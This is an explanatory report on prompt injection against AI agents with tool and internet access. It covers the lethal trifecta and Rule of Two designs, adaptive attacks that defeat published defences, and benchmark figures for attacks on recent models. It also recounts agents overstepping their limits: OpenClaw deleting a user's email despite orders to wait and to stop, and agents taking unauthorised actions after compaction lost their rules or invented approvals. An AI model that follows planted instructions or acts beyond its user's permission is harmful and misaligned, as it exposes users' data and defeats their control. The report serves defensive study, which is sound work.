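# Why guardrails and per-action permissions fall short for AI agents with internet access

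## How agents are hijacked, and the restrictions meant to stop it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a web search, a database query or a shell command, and reading the results. People use agents to write software, sort email, answer customers and look things up online, and in nearly all of this work the agent reads material written by strangers. Anyone who can place text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, may be able to make the agent act for them instead of its user. Security researchers have called this prompt injection since 2022. Depending on what it has the ability to do, a hijacked agent can send private data to an outsider, delete files or spend money, while a hijacked chatbot just gives a bad answer.

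Operators (the companies or people who set up and run agents) try to contain the risk by restricting what the agent reads, what it may do, or both. How well a restriction works depends a good deal on how the agent chooses its next step.

### The agent loop

An online shop might use a support assistant that reads customers' tickets, queries a database of customer records, browses the web for product and delivery information, and posts replies. A conventional program, which developers call the harness, runs the assistant's language model.

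The harness first combines the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the request, in this case to deal with the next ticket, into one long text. The model continues that text with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run one operation with stated arguments. The harness runs the operation, adds the result to the end of the text and passes it all back to the model, which produces the next tool call from the whole text. For a ticket about a late parcel, the loop might run four times, to read the ticket, look up the order, open the courier's tracking page and post a reply.

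Now suppose an attacker files a ticket that contains, besides a plausible complaint, an instruction to look up other customers' records and include them in the reply. The ticket's text is part of the same input sequence as the operator's instructions. If the model follows the attacker's instruction, its next two tool calls are a database query and a reply to a ticket, both of which the assistant makes routinely. The query brings the records into the model's text, and the reply sends them to the attacker, who didn't have to steal a password or exploit a programming error.

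Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that agents can be hijacked because everything an agent reads ends up in one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Developers train models to give the operator's text priority, and a harness can label tool results as data, not instructions. Both measures make a model less likely to obey planted text, but they don't rule it out.

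Making a model ignore every instruction in a tool result would not work either. If a customer asks for an answer in French, the request is an instruction in untrusted text, but the assistant should follow it. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare prompt injection to dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches more code. Their example is a tool's documentation, which has to change the agent's behaviour so that the agent can learn to use the tool. The hard part is separating these necessary changes from harmful ones.

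### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, a much older attack on websites. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly built website pastes whatever a visitor types into a query, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. In both attacks, a system treats data as instructions.

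The comparison with SQL injection is misleading about the remedy. Web developers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program fixes the structure of the query first and passes the visitor's text separately as a value. The database engine never interprets that value as a command, whatever it contains. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no place for such a barrier because it does not separate data from instructions and there is "only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, training models to prefer the operator's instructions and marking which passages are data all try to impose a distinction that the model itself lacks. David C therefore expects that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Google's Gavish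 (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise treats it as an ongoing problem.

David C prefers another old idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The support assistant is an example, because it can query the customer database and the attacker cannot. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore judge the risk pessimistically, by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If the answer is intolerable, the job may not suit a language model at all.

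The confused deputy also shows the limits of checking credentials. When the hijacked assistant queries the database, it presents its own valid credential. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised, so security teams must also verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. David C quotes a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. After reading a customer's ticket, the assistant could then see only what that customer may see. This would stop the attack above, but it would also stop the assistant from consulting, say, the shop's internal notes on a faulty product, which a human colleague would readily do.

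### The restrictions in common use

Most operators do something less drastic, and usually several things at once. For the support assistant the options look like this:

- Prompt steering means telling the agent in its prompt, or in a rules file, what it must and must not do: treat tickets as information, never reveal one customer's details to another. These rules sit in the same token sequence as the planted text.
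- Filters and classifiers examine incoming text for signs of an attack, or examine a proposed action for signs of harm. Some match known phrases, an approach David C distrusts because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. Others use a second model to judge meaning. Those, together with prompt steering, are semantic guardrails: they work only as well as a model interprets.
- Per-action permission is a decision to allow or block one tool call. A fixed rule, a person or a classifier can make it. A member of staff might have to approve every refund, for example.
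- Fine-grained tokens are access credentials limited to named resources and named operations. The assistant's token might open the table of orders and keep the table of payment cards shut.
- Read-only access lets the assistant look at records without changing them.
- Allow lists name the commands or internet destinations that the agent may use, while the harness blocks everything else or refers it to a person.

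Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the right permissions depend on the task, which nobody knows until the user states it. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on an issue in a software project, which requires write access to one comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires no write access. An access token issued in advance has to cover everything the agent might reasonably need, so it grants more access than any one task requires.

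An agent with read-only access can still send data out. Fetching a web page counts as reading, but it sends a request to whoever runs the server, and the address in that request can contain data. Willison's other examples are loading an image and offering the user a link to click. Any operation that can get information to an outsider is an outgoing channel, and an agent usually has more of these than its operator intended. Sending private data through such a channel is called exfiltration.

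Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, sorts controls into probabilistic ones, such as classifiers, and deterministic ones, such as a limit on which tools an agent has. The wording of a ticket can't change the decision of a deterministic control outside the model, but the control may still check the wrong thing. In the support example, both tool calls pass because the token covers customer records, the allow list includes the shop's own ticket system, and the assistant is supposed to reply to tickets. The harm comes from combining the calls, which puts one customer's data in a reply to somebody else. Christodorescu and colleagues list secure information flow as a separate principle of computer security, under which even a valid request needs a check on what its response would contain and who would receive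 it. Data-flow rules, which track where data came from and restrict where it may go, are meant to provide that check.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

If checking decisions one at a time misses the harm, a designer can look at the agent's combination of abilities. Willison's lethal trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it out. The support assistant has all three by design. Other agents acquire them by accident, because the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents, encourages users to connect programs (MCP servers) from different sources. A user might add a mail tool one week and a browsing tool the next without deciding to build a risky system.

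Willison advises such users to avoid the combination entirely. Vendors' fixes suggest that the outgoing channel is the easiest part to give up. Willison lists 17 products and features in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing that channel. The model could still fall for the planted text, but it could no longer send out the data it found.

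Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published in October of that year, builds on the trifecta and turns it into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

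Both [B] and [C] are wider than Willison's versions. "Change state" takes in deleting files and making payments, so the rule covers sabotage and fraud as well as theft. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants the agent under supervision, by a person who approves its actions or by some other reliable check. Meta works the rule through for a hypothetical email assistant, and the same choices carry over to the support assistant:

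| Property given up | Email assistant (Meta's example) | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| [A] untrusted input | handles mail from trusted senders only | answers staff questions, never customers' tickets |
| [B] private data | works in a test environment without real mail | explains products but cannot look up an order |
| [C] outward action | writes to trusted recipients only, or after a person has checked the draft | drafts replies for staff to send, with no free browsing |

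The right-hand column shows what the assistant loses under each restriction. Without [A] it can't do its job, and without [B] it can do only the easy part. Giving up [C] keeps most of the value but puts a member of staff back into every conversation. Meta's other designs give up less where the work allows. A travel assistant asks for confirmation before booking and may open only web addresses returned by a trusted source, not ones it has constructed itself. A research assistant browses freely in an isolated browser with none of the user's logins. An agent's restrictions can also change partway through a task, so that it reads the web first and then permanently loses its ability to communicate externally before it touches internal systems.

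Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance because a user confirms a warning without reading it. That matters for the [C] row, where safety may depend on a person checking drafts all day. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that approvals people click through create an illusion of oversight, and it concedes that narrowing an agent's scope can make it less usable.

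### Measuring safety and usefulness

Claims about safeguards rely on a few rates. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that a safeguard lets through. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that the safeguard blocks. Usefulness is usually measured as the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes with the safeguard on, but it should also account for delay and demands on the user's attention.

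A filter's error rates alone do not determine how many attacks succeed or how often harmless work is interrupted. An attack that the filter misses can still fail because the model ignores the planted text or has no way to send data out. And because harmful actions are rare, even a low false-block rate can cause many interruptions. Suppose the support assistant makes 10,000 tool calls in a week, ten of them harmful, and a classifier has a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-block rate. It blocks nine harmful calls, lets one through, and blocks about a hundred harmless ones. More than nine in ten blocked calls are therefore harmless, and reviewers who see so many false alarms may stop checking carefully.

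Security engineers also judge percentages more harshly than most people would. Willison calls stopping 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security, and Christodorescu and colleagues observe that when a monitor correctly denies access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. The reason is that an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

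1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100 this comes to about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with very strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, 4.7% succeeded at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If attempts were independent, about 38% would succeed within ten and 99% within a hundred. One likely explanation is that some situations are harder to attack than others. If attacks never work in half of all situations and work 2% of the time in the other half, the average success rate is still 1%, but a hundred attempts succeed in only about 43% of situations. The formula underestimates the attacker's chances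 when the attacker learns from each failure, as in an adaptive attack, which is revised repeatedly against the particular defence in place.

An attack success rate means little without the setting, which matters at least as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation, reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

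Newer models do much better, which is the best evidence against pessimism about training as a defence. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic measured no successful attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. On Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In figures from August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models let through roughly 3 to 4% of indirect attacks, which arrive in material the agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns that such percentages describe a company's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. Zero out of 129 is a strong result, but the usual 95% bound still allows a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and that assumes real attackers would use methods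 similar to the testers'.

### Attacks in practice

A Google survey published in April 2026 found few malicious prompt injections on the public web. It drew on Common Crawl, an archive that takes in two to three billion pages a month. Google's researchers searched for typical phrases, used the company's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were articles about prompt injection, which suggests that a phrase filter would block many harmless pages. The genuine cases were largely pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, guidance for AI summaries, and efforts to keep agents off a site. The few malicious ones aimed to steal data or delete files, and they were crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without absolute counts it is hard to tell how significant that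 growth is.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive and found injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in a million. Two further sources brought the total to some 15,300 injections, of which only 13 sought data. Those 13 mainly targeted customer-support agents, which often have access to customer data and internal systems. The researchers also asked 13 models to summarize a sample of the injected pages. Small models reading plain text obeyed the planted instruction 8% of the time, and commercial closed models did so in 0.6% of all runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it. Models were more likely to obey when the page had been stripped down to plain text, which many harnesses do to save space, because this removed the signs that the instruction had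 been hidden from human readers.

Neither survey bears directly on the support assistant. The models in the second survey had no tools to misuse. Both surveys searched public pages for known phrases, so they did not cover emails, tickets or anything behind a login. An attacker who wants a shop's customer records has no reason to put the attack on a public page.

Some attacks appear more purposeful. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint found pages with complete payment instructions for agents that can spend money, although neither Forcepoint nor Google saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Zscaler, another security firm, had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.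 The same month, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams breaking AI agents in four different ways within ten days. The targets included Anthropic's browser extension Claude for Chrome.

Demonstrations like these still far outnumber known crimes. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, also from July 2026, describes tools on criminal forums, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. The invitations can enter a victim's calendar automatically, and an agent may summarise them before any person has looked. Proofpoint guesses that criminals have not made more use of such attacks so far because deceiving people still works so well that they have had little reason to switch. It expects this to change as businesses deploy more agents that criminals can reach.

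## Warnings and filters against planted text: twelve defences tested again

If criminals take up planted text in earnest, as Proofpoint expects, many operators will rely on warning the model about it or screening it before the model reads it. Both defences leave the agent's tools and permissions unchanged, so they are easy to add to a system that already works. The people who proposed such defences also tended to report excellent results, often with almost no successful attacks.

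In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences. Ten concern prompt injection. The other two mainly try to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants harmful content from the model. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, thought the usual tests were too easy. Most developers had tried their defence against a fixed list of known attacks, or against a general-purpose attack program not adjusted to it. When Nasr and colleagues adjusted the attack to the defence, they got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

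### How the defences are supposed to work

The earliest prompting defences were one-line instructions, such as an order not to browse, which attackers countered by planting the opposite order. Later defences are more elaborate. Spotlighting puts special delimiters around part of the text to distinguish trusted from untrusted passages, and tells the model to concentrate on the trusted part. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. For the support assistant, the harness would add the ticket to the model's text and then restate the job below it. Both defences assume that planted text works by distracting the model from what the user wanted.

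Detectors are classifiers that screen incoming text, and the harness withholds whatever they flag. Nasr and colleagues tested four: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Model Armor is proprietary. The other three are each built on BERT, an older type of small language model, and trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks.

The remaining injection defences either train the agent's own model on examples of attacks (StruQ and MetaSecAlign) or rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON, which is in the second group, runs the agent once normally and then again with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results from the first run. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the tool results and not from the user, so MELON treats it as the result of an injection.

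### How an adaptive attack works

An adaptive attack is a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each one came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates whatever will produce the next batch. A fixed test set has only the first step, and somebody took that step before the defence existed. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four forms:

- Gradient methods calculate, from the model's internal workings, which small changes to a text would make the desired output more likely. They are slow and unreliable. The best-known one, GCG, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or about 256,000 queries, to tune a string of 20 tokens. The researchers used it only against RPO, one of the two jailbreak defences.
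- In the reinforcement-learning form, a language model writes the attacks and training adjusts that model according to how well they score. For each case it had 32 sessions of five tries, and the researchers gave it the section of each defence's paper that explains the method.
- The search form leaves the attacking model as it is and evolves the texts. One model rewrites earlier attempts, another grades the results from 1 to 10, and a program keeps a varied stock of the best for the next round. Without the grades, the search could not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.
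- In the human form, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each try and revise their text accordingly.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker strong advantages in these tests, following the convention in computer security that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows its design and has plenty of computing power. Someone attacking a real shop's AI assistant would normally know less about its defences.

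### Why a reminder of the user's task doesn't help

The researchers tested the two prompting defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, files, chat channels and travel bookings. Each scenario pairs a task from the user with a task from an attacker, who controls some of the text that a tool returns. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but attacks found by adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

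The detailed results make Spotlighting's original 1% look even less impressive. It was measured on MetaSecAlign, a model specially trained against injection, which let through only 5% of the fixed attacks without Spotlighting. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attacks' success rate only from 30% to 28%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted all the fixed attacks without any defence, so any defence tested on that model would have appeared perfect against them.

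The table gives results for these two models. The adaptive search had up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | User tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attacks succeed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive search succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive search succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
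| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the 95% figure. On that model, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. The drop may be a real benefit, but results vary a lot between runs of the search, and the rise to 81% with Protect AI's detector is probably noise. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the prompting defences barely slowed the attacker. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defence and 14 with either prompting defence.

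Many of the winning texts presented the attacker's task as a prerequisite for the user's task. If a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, for example, the planted text might make an extra step look necessary for finding out. The model has a reason to take that step only if it remembers the customer's question, so repeating the question underneath the ticket helps the attacker, if it has any effect. Delimiters have a similar weakness, because the planted text can pass for information about how to carry out a trusted instruction without posing as one itself.

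The model can't refuse every prerequisite it finds in a tool result, either. Real tasks often include them, such as a form to fill in before a refund or a page that has to load before the tracking number appears. Christodorescu and colleagues raised the same difficulty with tool documentation.

Human contestants also broke through, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Often only a small share of submissions succeeded, well under 1% against GPT-5 Mini. But the contest also ran each scenario without the defence, and Spotlighting made no consistent difference. On four of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. This is weak evidence that Spotlighting does harm, because each comparison covers a single scenario and the contestants varied widely in skill.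 It does suggest that Spotlighting did little to hinder the contestants, who were not told whether a defence was running.

In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, and the program succeeded in 69%. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and two others did worse than the program, so much of the human advantage came from having hundreds of people try.

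### Detectors

Adaptive search also got past the detectors, succeeding at least 90% of the time against three of the four on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71% of the time against PIGuard. In these tests the attacker saw the detector's verdict and confidence score, so it could revise a text until it no longer looked suspicious. An outside attacker on a live service wouldn't normally see either, but anyone can download PromptGuard and test attacks on a private copy. The contestants, who had no such scores, still produced hundreds of successful attacks across the detectors.

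Many of the successful texts look like ordinary office messages, such as a note about a company procedure or a reminder to tell a colleague something. Their wording isn't hostile. They are attacks only because of who wrote them and what the user asked for, and a detector that reads only the text doesn't have that information. A developer could make the detector flag all such messages, but then it would flag the genuine ones too.

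The first column of the table shows how much useful work the filters already prevent. With PIGuard, which held up best, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. It also redacted some of the secrets that the simulated attackers were after, because it mistook the secrets for attacks, and the researchers had to leave those cases out. PromptGuard hardly reduced task completion, but it barely affected even the fixed attacks. None of the four filters combined strong protection with a tolerable loss of useful work.

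Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop careless attacks. That has some value, since most injections on the public web are crude. But the researchers' own attacks also got through when several detectors were combined.

MELON compares actions, so it doesn't have to judge wording. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, it reduced the share of contestants' submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%. The search program did better than the contestants by finding texts that affect the agent only when it is working on the user's real request, not when it is summarising. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the program succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about MELON and in 95% with that information. Contestants also found 69 successful attacks.

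Training on known attacks fared no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but adaptive search raised that to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones, while generating fresh attacks throughout training did help.

### What strict filtering costs

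Fokou (2026), in *Parallax*, measured how making a filter stricter, the obvious response to missed attacks, can affect legitimate work. Parallax is a design in which the language model can only propose actions. A separate program checks each proposal before carrying it out, first with fixed rules, then with a classifier and, in doubtful cases, with another language model. Fokou tested this program by feeding it 280 harmful tool calls directly, as though an attacker had already taken over the model completely.

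With its default settings, the program blocked 98.9% of the 280 harmful calls, missing about three, and blocked no legitimate ones. The maximum-security settings blocked all 280, but they also blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions (36%). A classifier trained on injection text caused 14 of those 18 blocks. At the same rate, the support assistant would lose 3,600 of its 10,000 weekly tool calls.

The false blocks are likely due in part to the classifier's training. It was trained to recognise text that tries to manipulate a model, but here it judged proposed actions, which can legitimately contain commands, file names and imperative sentences. Fifty actions is also a small sample, and an operator's own mix of work could produce a much lower or higher rate. Even the default settings' result of zero false blocks among 50 legitimate actions could still mean a true rate of nearly 6%.

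### Do newer models make these defences unnecessary?

Nasr and colleagues tested models from 2025, and developers have since made their models much harder to hijack. Some of the best figures so far come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's September report on its tests of the model. Gray Swan ran the model through 37 scenarios using 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, chosen because they worked on several different models. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. On the same test, the strongest model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

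These attacks were a fixed set. Gray Swan's contestants had adapted them to other models, and Anthropic deliberately reports results only for models that the contestants had not targeted. The score also depends on which attacks are in the set. The Decoder had reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, but the September figure is 4.8%, probably because the newer edition of the test has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

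OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models let through 3 to 4% of indirect attacks. This is a share of individual attacks, so it is comparable at most to the single-attempt figures and doesn't measure how the models would fare against an attacker who keeps revising. The closest adaptive result for an OpenAI model is the 75% for GPT-5 Mini, an older and smaller model, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give false reassurance, citing Nasr and colleagues. It also publishes results from an adaptive attacker called Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The results below are for models with extended reasoning switched on. The "probes" are Anthropic's detectors, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

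| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 almost never failed on the fixed coding attacks (0.3% after 15 attempts), but it failed at least once in 31 of 40 coding scenarios against Shade. The scenarios differ and 200 attempts are many more than 15, but even the single-attempt rate is far higher against Shade. Fable 5.1 does clearly better than Opus 5 on the fixed attacks but worse on the adaptive ones, so an operator who chose between them by the fixed test could pick the model that Shade breaks more often.

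Sonnet 5 is the strongest evidence for training as a defence. It is smaller than Fable, yet it withstood 200 attempts in 33 of the 40 scenarios without a detector. No model in the 2025 study came close. The probes also worked well, cutting the attack success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters.

However, Gray Swan trained Shade on these scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the models in the table. An attacker who trained against Fable 5.1 or Sonnet 5 directly, with the probes running, might do considerably better. Attacks in the coding tests have probably already improved. In February, according to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, and it is unlikely that every later model in the table is worse than Opus 4.6.

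The models also keep changing, so any particular number here will date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes progress in Haiku 5.5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1.

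Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real life, since a real attacker doesn't know exactly how the target is set up and risks detection with every further attempt. That seems right for an attack on one company's agent, but it is less reassuring for agents that millions of people use in much the same form. Anthropic's own example is an attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand independent attempts would hijack one agent on average. But if the same model reads every copy, the attempts aren't independent, so most such emails would probably hijack nobody and an occasional one would hijack a great many agents at once. An attacker with an ordinary account can also test emails privately on their own agent until one works, and only then send it to everyone else.

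## Standing rules in the prompt: a deleted inbox and a repository rules file

Prompt steering can also fail without an attack. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that an AI agent had deleted her email even though she had told it to check with her first. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people connect to their email, calendar and other accounts.

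Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts the same day and described her screenshot. She had asked OpenClaw to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The screenshot shows it running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and kill the program. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes a conference speaker who soon went further and said the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

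Yue called it a rookie mistake. She said the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step that shortens the agent's history, and the agent lost her instruction. Her diagnosis may be incomplete, because she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and didn't know whether she had missed one.

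Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, which were only minutes old. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions that readers told Yue about a hard-coded OpenClaw command, triggered by a message containing only the word "stop". If they were right, her longer messages didn't trigger it and were just more text for the model to interpret.

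### How compaction loses a rule

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is called its context window. Each email an agent reads adds tokens, so a large inbox will eventually fill the window. According to *Compaction*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation, the harness then replaces older turns with a summary and keeps recent messages intact. An instruction from the start of a long job is therefore among the first things the harness condenses. The summary is meant to let the work continue, and a rule against deleting anything yet is easy to leave out because it isn't part of that work.

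Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. A long stretch of ordinary work followed, and then a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect. Across seven models and nine rules, no agent broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of sessions. When Chen left the rule out from the start, agents did the forbidden thing in 47% of sessions.

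Chen ran further tests on one model, GLM-5.1, to check whether it broke the rule because the rule had been lost or because the session was long. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in a long session that the harness did not summarise. It broke the rule 60% of the time when it worked from a summary that omitted the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The results also depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 1 of 15 sessions with its own summaries and in 8 of 15 with summaries by a DeepSeek model.

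Compaction raised violations by only 6 percentage points for rules that models tend to follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, but by 50 points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit. Yue's instruction belongs with the second group, because deleting old email is normal and helpful for an agent unless its user has forbidden it.

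The position of a rule also affected how well it held. Some harnesses exempt the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, from compaction, and a rule placed there remained fully effective. When the same rule came as a user's instruction, as Yue's did, violations rose by 50 points. After the deletions, OpenClaw wrote her rule into its memory file, which Tom's Hardware says survives compaction, but this protects the rule only if the harness then reloads the file. In Chen's tests, the harness compacted memory entries with the rest of the history, and violations rose by 45 points.

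To fix this, Chen has the harness keep an exact copy of each rule and reinsert it after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero, while agents still completed 99% of permitted requests. Prompt Sandwiching, which similarly repeats the user's request, did little against attackers, but Chen's fix only needed to keep the rules in the agent's context.

The 30% figure depends on how short the summaries are, and Chen set a tight word limit. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%. However, results may be worse than 30% on long jobs, because repeated compaction compounds the loss. The violation rate was 78% after four rounds.

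### Approvals that nobody gave

A summary can also introduce a permission the agent never had. Chu (2026) studied this in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, mainly with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on simulated office and coding tasks. A separate ledger recorded which actions were allowed. At compaction, the model wrote a handoff summary, and a fresh run of the same model (the successor) continued from it without the earlier history.

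In one case, a colleague approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary presented the approval as still valid, subject to a maintenance window. In other cases, the model treated a remark from someone with no authority as permission, for example a remark that small schedule changes don't need approval.

Chu took 30 summaries with false approvals and ran the successor four times from each, starting every run from the state at compaction. Successors took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original summaries. When neutral filler replaced the false approvals, they did so in 7 of 120. Replacing other sentences instead made almost no difference (25 of 120). Successors that received the full history took no unauthorised actions.

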